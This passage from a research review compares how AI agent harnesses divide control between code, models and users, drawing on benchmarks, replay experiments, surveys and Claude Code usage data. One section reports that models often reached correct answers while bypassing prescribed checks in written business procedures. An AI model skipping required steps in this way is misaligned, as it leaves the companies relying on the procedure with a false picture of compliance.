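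The higher success rate under model control may also have come from using more computation. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) separates "budget-matched" comparisons, which give each design the same amount of computation, from "natural-execution" comparisons, which let each design use as much as it needs. Lwin and Kumar's is a natural-execution comparison. Model control used 3.5 times as many tokens as their pipeline. With that many tokens, the pipeline could have made several translations of each program and kept the best.

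Extra fixed steps aren't always worthwhile, however. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), adding a second search to a fixed question-answering pipeline raised its score only from 0.1625 to 0.1698, on a scale of 0 to 1, and nearly doubled the running time. A version with an added verification step scored lower and cost more. Some questions needed the extra step, but the pipeline also ran it on easy ones.

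### Swapping the harness

Swapping the whole harness is easier than rewriting one decision, but results vary even between identical runs, so a swap needs to be compared with an unchanged rerun. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Their main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

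On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%.

Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, on which the average difference in pass rate between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). Claude Code sends the model the most text with every step and mini-SWE-agent the least, so this is some evidence that long instructions and specialised tools matter little to the pass rate on average.

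Liu and Han also checked whether each harness had its own set of tasks that it reliably solved. They compared two runs per harness for two of the models. On twelve tasks, only one harness in a pair succeeded in each run. The same harness succeeded both times on five of those tasks, and a different one succeeded each time on the other seven, which is about what chance would produce.

There were exceptions for particular models:

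- With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. On the larger set, the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

The likely cause of the Qwen result is a branch in the code for replies that hit the length limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher limit on the affected tasks, which fits this explanation, though the difference could still be chance.

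Small test sets can hide real effects. Liu and Han would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time with 45 tasks, but with 445 tasks they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A single run can also suggest an effect that isn't there. In one run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but over two runs the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

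The three harnesses differ mostly in their tools, instructions and handling of long conversations. All three are tool-calling loops, so the study doesn't compare loops with pipelines. The choice of harness affects cost more clearly than success. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but with others the difference was under 10%.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from a single comparison. Its SPELL harness and Claude Code each solved 42 of 80 terminal tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, at a cost of about $55 for SPELL and $54 for Claude Code. Both solved the same 36 tasks, and each solved six that the other didn't.

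### Replaying a run from one step

A replay tests a single choice. The experimenter restores the situation just before a step in a recorded run, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agent continue. The experimenter has to repeat this several times because the agent may act differently each time.

The original action needs replaying too, since a failed agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this formula:

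effect = (successes after the new action − successes after the original action) / k

Here k, the number of continuations from each action, was five. The experiment used 62 failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. Restarting at a random step with the agent's own action led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a researcher would have credited those recoveries to the new action.

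In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds correctly, but the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email, an effect of (5 − 1)/5, or 80 percentage points. Replacing the refund at step 42 with a larger one led to no successes, compared with three in five for the original refund, an effect of −60 points.

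The original refund was already correct. The three successes that followed it happened because restarting at step 42 gave the agent another chance to write the email. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) points out that resampling any step also resamples every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. This method found the right step in an artificial three-step run with a known cause, a much easier case than a real agent's run.

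A step can also affect the result by changing what the agent chooses next. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that such a step can have a large total effect even if its direct effect is almost zero. For example, opening a file changes nothing in a project, but it may convince a coding agent that the bug is in that file. An experimenter who replaced that step and then forced the rest of the run to stay the same would miss this effect.

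The same method can test the effect of what a tool returned instead of what the model chose. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned, keeps all the earlier steps identical, and lets the search agent continue. Any systematic change in what follows is due to the missing document.

#### How often a choice decides the outcome

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-benchVerified. The agent solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. On these 105 tasks, differences in the model's choices between runs never changed the result, although more runs might have revealed rare exceptions.

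For 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved, they restarted the agent from many points along the way and measured its chance of success at each:

V(hₜ) = the probability of success, given everything up to step t

The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. In one failed run, its chance of success stays at 0.5 until step 12, when it falls to 0.1, and reaches 0 at step 20. Step 12 accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 lost, or 80%.

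They also asked four AI models to read the failed runs and name the first mistake. The team tested 95 distinct steps that the models named, and 64 showed no fall in the chance of success. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. A mistake that looks decisive in a trace often does not decide the result, although the team probably missed some real effects because 16 continuations before and after a step are too few to detect a fall of ten points reliably.

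The method takes a lot of computation, averaging 331 continuations per failed run. A shop would do better to replay only the choices it worries about, such as whether to issue a refund.

#### Whether the replay is faithful

A replay is informative only if it restores everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved and restored 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Of the 24 restored runs, 9 diverged from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time.

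The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Copies restored from the same state agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. Saving the missing position removed every divergence. The final scores matched in all cases despite the divergences, so it is unclear how often such errors would change a conclusion.

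Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing an unedited replay with the live run and reporting how often the two agree. Shen and colleagues dropped any run they couldn't reproduce, and reconstructed 70 of 94.

### The case for keeping control flow in code

*LLM-as-Code* uses probability to argue that loops and branches belong in the program. Suppose the task is to summarise eight web pages. A loop in code visits each page exactly once. A model that runs the loop itself might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A better model would raise this figure, but never to 100%.

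The calculation shows how rare perfect runs are, but an imperfect run can still succeed. A model that detects a skipped page can go back to it, and most of the apparent mistakes that Shen and colleagues tested had no measurable effect. The argument is strongest when an error is irreversible or nobody would notice it, such as a missing page in a long report.

The experimental evidence in *LLM-as-Code* is weaker than its argument. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent with its loop in code completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, within 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The two systems differ in far more than who controls the loop, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of moving that control into code.

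*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled test. Its system plans trips with a program that experts wrote, and calls the model only for limited tasks such as choosing a restaurant. The system satisfied every requirement on 35.56% of 1,000 planning tasks, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a team of agents using the same model.

The experts' program may have had an advantage because it contained rules that ATLAS had never seen. To test this, Qiu and colleagues put all the rules into the prompts of three rival systems and reran 100 tasks. Their system scored 37.20, and the best rival, ATLAS, scored 24.50. They describe these scores as the average share of rules satisfied, but the same average calculated from their main results would be about 71 for their system and 64 for ATLAS, so the scores may be pass rates. Either way, the gap suggests that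 enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it in a prompt.

The program's gains came mostly from the rules it enforced. Across the 1,000 tasks, it broke common-sense rules, such as never repeating a restaurant, 11 times, while ATLAS broke them 275 times. But it broke the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget limit, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues explain that their program had focused on the common-sense rules. Its advantage also depended on the model, shrinking to 5 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

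Their example from production is a program that diagnoses servers running out of memory. Copying a server's memory briefly freezes the server, so the program won't do this while the server is handling customers' requests. Before the developers added this check, about six incidents per quarter involved a copy from a busy server, and afterwards none did. This is good evidence for the check but not for a fixed pipeline, because a tool-calling loop could include the same check.

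### How reliably models follow a written procedure

Moving the steps of a procedure into code would gain little if models followed written procedures perfectly. Schabert and Peters (2026) tested whether they do in *One Step at a Time*, using business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and checking new corporate customers. They compared giving the model the whole procedure in the prompt with having a server release one step at a time, waiting for the model to report that it had finished each step. They ran 15,475 trials with four models.

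| Model | Followed the procedure from the prompt | Followed it step by step | Change in accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points (could be chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

"Followed" here means using at least half of the expected tools, which is a lenient standard. When the standard is using all of them, the step-by-step version did worse with GLM 5 (84% against 87%) and Kimi K2.5 (83% against 89%).

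With the procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers about corporate customers came from runs that bypassed the prescribed checks. A company that looked only at the answers would miss these failures and think its procedure was working.

The step-by-step version cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, the opposite of Lwin and Kumar's result. Fixed control saves money when it prevents needless steps, but a server that makes the model report after every step adds work. The server's instructions were also shorter and included extra guidance for each step, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions rather than the change in who set the order.

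Other tests point to the same weakness. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models five times on each of 285 tasks with written procedures, and none reached very high compliance. *AgentLTL* (2026) found that most violations involved calling tools in the wrong order, an error that fixed control would prevent.

Giving the model a prescribed procedure may also have little effect on the result. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* tested an instruction for a coding agent to research, plan, implement and then verify. At the lowest of three reasoning-effort settings, the instruction left accuracy unchanged and raised costs by 56%. At the medium setting, the agent gained eight tasks and lost four, and at the highest it gained five and lost two. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

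### The reply from open-ended tasks

A developer can put the steps in code only if somebody knows them in advance. *LLM-as-Code* limits its claim to tasks with a known structure and leaves open-ended research and brainstorming to the model. Lwin and Kumar make the same exception for exploratory changes to software and projects with incomplete specifications.

The step-by-step procedures show what can go wrong when the structure is only partly known or has many branches. Schabert and Peters found that the share of correct answers backed by the required tool use fell by an average of 21.6 points for classifying videos and 14.0 points for detecting referral abuse. These procedures contain decision trees, and a model that sees only the current step can't look ahead. A server that chose the next step from the tool results might avoid this loss, but they didn't test one.

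Qiu and colleagues tried their approach on 30 simulated science experiments. The fixed program solved 17 and a ReAct agent solved 13. Both failed on several kinds of task that required discovery, such as growing plants and working out how traits are inherited, because the program couldn't anticipate the steps and the model didn't find them. It is therefore plausible that model control does better on open-ended tasks, but these studies contain little direct evidence that it does.

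When the outline of a task is known but the details are not, a developer can put a tool-calling loop inside a fixed workflow. Each stage would then need its own test, because moving a decision into code could improve the results of one stage but worsen those of another.

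## What surveys and usage data show about deployed agents

Some companies put a model-controlled loop inside a fixed workflow. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The developers set the order of these stages, and the model decides how to carry out each one.

This agent is one of 20 case studies by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed the teams behind these systems between April and November 2025, and also surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot.

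### How companies structure their agents

In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a structured workflow, meaning that developers defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Some of these workflows had more than 20 subtasks. Only one agent explored without such constraints. It updated code for newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and worked in a sandbox with strict automated checks. Teams said they limited their agents' freedom to keep the agents reliable and easy to control.

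Of the study's figures, 16 of 20 is the most informative about how control is divided between code and the model, but it isn't a delegated share because it counts systems, not decisions. If the model in the insurance agent made three decisions in each of the three stages, and code decided after each stage whether to continue, the model would make 9 of the 12 decisions. The delegated share would be 75%, even though the agent has a structured workflow.

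The figure also doesn't show whether code enforces the order of the steps. Some of the teams limited their agents with prompts as well as a restricted set of tools. Prompts grew over time as developers added policies and exceptions. About 12% of the 33 surveyed systems with a reported prompt length had prompts longer than 10,000 tokens.

*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 recorded conference talks, also found that in many business settings, prompts written in advance set out the steps, the tools and the order of execution. If nothing in the code enforces that order, the developer writes the sequence but the model executes it. Pan and colleagues' figure is therefore better evidence of who writes the plan than of what carries it out.

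The talks, given between September 2024 and September 2025, also suggest that how much is left to the model depends on the type of product. Systems that automate a whole process often use tightly controlled workflows, while interactive assistants leave more of the control flow to the model. This fits the case studies, 15 of which could work without a user waiting for each reply.

Su and colleagues don't say how many talks support each finding. A language model extracted the findings from transcripts, and the team kept those that at least two of three other models confirmed. Two of the researchers then checked the results. The study is useful for learning which designs companies talk about, but not for estimating how common those designs are.

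### How long agents run before a person steps in

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed systems could run at most ten steps before they needed input from the user, and 47% could run at most four. Sixty people answered the question.

These figures describe how work is divided between a person and the model. Suppose one company has a fixed pipeline of eight steps that ends with a review, and another has a tool-calling loop that needs approval after eight actions. Both would answer "ten or fewer", though the model might select none of the steps in the pipeline and all of them in the loop. Pan and colleagues cite the 68% as evidence that companies use static workflows, but the survey question didn't cover whether the model selects the steps.

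Even as a measure of human involvement, the figure is approximate. The survey counted other software as a "user", and software was the main user of 7.5% of the deployed systems. Respondents also reported how many steps a system could run, not how many it usually ran. A system with a limit of several hundred steps might stop after five on most tasks.

Adding prototypes and research systems to the sample shifts the answers toward longer runs. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that teams deliberately restrict agents before deploying them. That matches what the interviewed teams said, although research systems may also run longer because they attempt different tasks.

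The sample limits how far these results generalize. The researchers began with contacts at large technology companies and expanded from there, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They advertised the survey through events, an online course and their professional networks. Respondents who had worked on several agents could choose which one to describe, and the instructions suggested the one they knew best or the one closest to production.

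The 68% comes from 60 answers, so its margin of error would be about 12 percentage points even if the sample were random. The sample wasn't random, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Product documentation also gives evidence about the user's role. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which describes 30 products as of 31 December 2025, found that chat assistants mostly operate at L1 to L3 on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy levels, while browser agents operate at L4 or L5. Users of Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, can't easily step in between sending a request and getting the result. The level can also vary within one product. An assistant's ordinary chat may be at L1 while its "deep research" feature runs at L3 to L5.

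The index included only products capable of at least L2 autonomy and of three or more tool calls without the user's help, so it can't show how common simpler agents are. Staufer and colleagues based their autonomy levels on public documents and demonstrations, without running tests, so the levels describe what each product allows. Measuring how much freedom people actually give an agent requires usage data.

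### How users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses records from Claude Code and from customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, a turn starts when the model begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over the months before the study. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a growing user base and a return to work projects after the holidays may explain the fall.

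Turn length is an imperfect measure of how much a user leaves to the agent. A faster model or subagents working in parallel can do the same work in a shorter turn. If the model runs tests that take 20 minutes, the turn becomes 20 minutes longer, even though the model makes no extra decisions.

Users approved actions automatically more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

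Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but other explanations could account for part of the change:

- Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may simply have needed time to find a setting they preferred.
- Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which call for more corrections.
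- The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust the agent from the start.

Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would help to separate a change in behaviour from a difference between users.

Automatic approval removes the user's veto but needn't change the delegated share, because the model was already choosing the actions.

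The model also decides when to involve the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. In these cases, the model decides to ask and the user decides which approach to take. Anthropic describes stopping to ask as the model limiting its own autonomy, but acknowledges that it is also a form of agency.

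#### What Anthropic can see of other companies' agents

Anthropic has much less information about agents that other companies build on its models. It can't reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it couldn't measure how long sessions lasted or what ended them. Instead, it examined a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls. Claude judged what the agent was doing in each one from the instructions and earlier conversation included in the request.

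About 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. When Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand, it found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so it treats these figures as upper bounds. The classifications could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff might review the result later in software that Anthropic can't see.

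Counting tool calls also gives long runs more weight. Software development made up nearly half of the calls in the sample, and Anthropic notes that this work tends to take many calls per task.

### Who makes the planning and execution decisions

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) took a more direct approach. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a language model acting as a classifier did three things:

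1. It listed the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. It labeled each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).
3. It credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude made the rest.

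Suppose a user writes, "Let customers reset their passwords, and send the link through our existing email service." The user has made two planning decisions, one about the feature and one about the approach. Claude then chooses which files to open, writes the code and picks the tests to run. Claude might also decide that the reset link should expire after an hour. That decision could reasonably count as planning or execution, and the label would affect both percentages.

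#### From the two percentages to a total

Combining the two averages into a total share requires knowing the number of decisions of each type. The table applies the averages to hypothetical sessions.

| Session | Planning decisions | Execution decisions | Harness decisions | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly execution | 10 | 40 | Not counted | 35/50, or 70% |
| Mostly planning | 30 | 20 | Not counted | 25/50, or 50% |
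| Mostly execution, with the harness included | 10 | 40 | 20 | 35/70, or 50% |

In the first session, Claude makes 3 of the 10 planning decisions and 32 of the 40 execution decisions. The last row has the same decisions by the user and Claude, plus 20 by the harness.

Anthropic's classifier has no category for the harness. If a permission rule blocks a command or a limit ends the run, the classifier has to either omit that decision or attribute it to the user or Claude. The 70% and 20% figures therefore measure the split between a person and the model, not how much the developer's code controls.

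Many of the listed decisions also aren't branching decisions. Choosing what code to write matters a lot to the user, but it usually doesn't change which step the harness runs next. A classifier built to find meaningful decisions may also miss small branches, such as opening one more file. Counting branches in the same sessions could therefore give quite different percentages.

#### How Anthropic checked the classifier

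The most concrete check Anthropic describes is of a different classifier, which identified the type of work in each session. Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code, and more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code had such changes. That is good evidence for the work labels, but a record of changed lines can't show who decided to change them.

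Anthropic says that its classifiers, as a group, follow the automatic records in the expected directions and agree with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. A majority is a fairly weak standard, and two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic also warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. In the earlier comparison by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the model and the human coder often disagreed about what a log supported, which is a reason for caution here.

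Claude took about ten actions per turn on average, about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. This is some indirect evidence that the classifier can tell these last two kinds of session apart, at least roughly.

The amount of work per instruction also depended on the user, even within the same product. A typical prompt from someone rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. The difference shrank but remained after Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family. But a model rated the users' expertise, partly from how precisely they wrote their requests, and a precise request may itself make longer runs possible.

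Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that people can use Claude Code productively and stay in charge. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the sessions are private, but they could test a similar classifier on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that Anthropic used for many of its published examples. If several people labeled the decisions in a few short sessions, how often they agreed would show how clear the categories are.

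The study also excludes non-interactive use, such as runs started by an automated process. Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. Users probably make fewer decisions during these runs because nobody is there to answer questions or interrupt, but they may still make many beforehand by writing detailed instructions.

### Custom harnesses and configuration files

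Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their own harness, calling the model directly without an agent framework. They said they did so mainly because they needed to connect the agent to their company's own systems, they found the basic loop easy to write, and some had security rules that prohibited certain outside libraries.

In the survey, by contrast, 61% of deployed systems used a framework. LangChain and LangGraph were the most common, at 25%. Only 29 people answered, so the margin of error would be about 18 points even for a random sample.

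Pan and colleagues suggest that teams move to custom code as their systems mature. Two of the teams they interviewed had started with frameworks such as CrewAI and replaced them before production. But the survey offers little support for a general trend. If teams generally moved away from frameworks, the share using one should be lower among deployed systems, but it was almost the same when prototypes and research systems were included. The interviews may have reached more teams with the staff to build their own harness, since 15 of the 20 came from late-stage or mature organisations.

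Either way, framework documentation describes only part of what companies do, just as it does for the coding harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues audited.

#### What coding projects configure

Open-source projects provide some evidence of how developers adapt existing harnesses. Coding tools let a team store instructions and settings in the project's repository, alongside its code. In February 2026, *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,853 GitHub repositories that configure at least one of five tools: Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and Codex. Only 131 (4.6%) defined any subagents. Those repositories contained 450 subagents in total, with a median of two per repository.

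*A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection from March, with 884 subagent files across 4,738 repositories. The share of repositories with subagents ranged from 6.8% for those that use Claude Code to 13.2% for those that use Codex. The Codex figure represents only seven of 53 repositories, and some of the seven may have defined their subagents for another tool, since a repository can contain files for several tools and, in the February study, Codex had no way to define subagents in a repository. The difference therefore doesn't show that Codex users delegate more.

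The increase from 450 subagent files to 884 isn't a reliable measure of growth either. The March collection started from a different sample and used a better method to identify real software projects, which added many repositories. The number of subagent files per 100 repositories rose much less, from about 16 to about 19.

These files are also weak evidence of how often models start subagents, because a role file may never be used and a model can start a general-purpose subagent without one. A repository with no role files could produce runs with dozens of subagents, and only traces would show them.

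The files give better evidence of whether developers write rules as text or as code. In the March collection, 4,463 repositories, or 94%, had a context file, whose instructions the harness adds to the model's prompt in every session. Only 101, or 2%, had hooks, which can block an action. Skills were mostly text too. In the February study, 85.5% of the 601 skills had no scripts, reference documents or other resources beyond the main instructions.

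Most of what these projects add is therefore guidance for the model to follow, rather than rules that code enforces. The harness still has its own permission checks in code, and settings files in some repositories can change them. Both collections cover only public projects, so companies with stricter requirements may use hooks more often.

### Why the results seem to conflict with the source code audits

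These findings seem to conflict with the audits of coding agents. Developers set the sequence of tasks in 16 of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, while Rombaut found that the model controls the loop in 10 of 13 coding agents, including one hybrid. Anthropic's June study attributes most of the planning to users. The table shows what each source measured.

| Source | Data from | Systems | What it measures | Division it describes |
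|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, interviews | April to November 2025 | 20 company agents | Whether developers set the task sequence | Code or model |
| Pan and colleagues, survey | July to October 2025 | 60 deployed agents | Steps before user input | Person or model |
| Anthropic, February study | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Code | Turn length, approvals and interruptions | Person or model |
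| Anthropic, June study | October 2025 to April 2026 | Claude Code | Planning and execution decisions | Person or model |
| Rombaut's audit | April 2026 | 13 open-source coding agents | What drives the main loop | User, code or model |
| Barbaste and colleagues' audit | July 2026 | 11 coding harnesses | How the harness is built | Mainly code or model |

The biggest difference is in the products. An insurance company knows its approval procedure before a request arrives, so it can write the stages into code. A coding agent might have to fix a spelling mistake or find the cause of a rare crash, and no single sequence of steps suits both. Coding agents can also check much of their work by running tests, while an error in an insurance claim may go unnoticed for weeks. Companies therefore have more reason to keep people and fixed steps in the insurance process.

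Timing may also explain part of the difference. Pan and colleagues finished their interviews five months before Rombaut published the audit and eight months before Barbaste and colleagues published theirs. Models and harnesses changed quickly over that period. Data from the June study end in April 2026, before Anthropic released dynamic workflows, so later sessions could show a different division. Nobody has repeated the same measurement on the same systems, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference is due to timing.

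The rest comes from asking different questions. In the password example, the user chose the feature and the email service, so the June classifier would correctly attribute the main planning decisions to the user. An auditor reading the harness would also be correct to say that the model drives the session, because the harness runs a loop in which the model selects every tool call and decides when to stop.

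An audit of deployed company agents could measure the user's role and the code's role in the same systems. Pan and colleagues say they are working on one.
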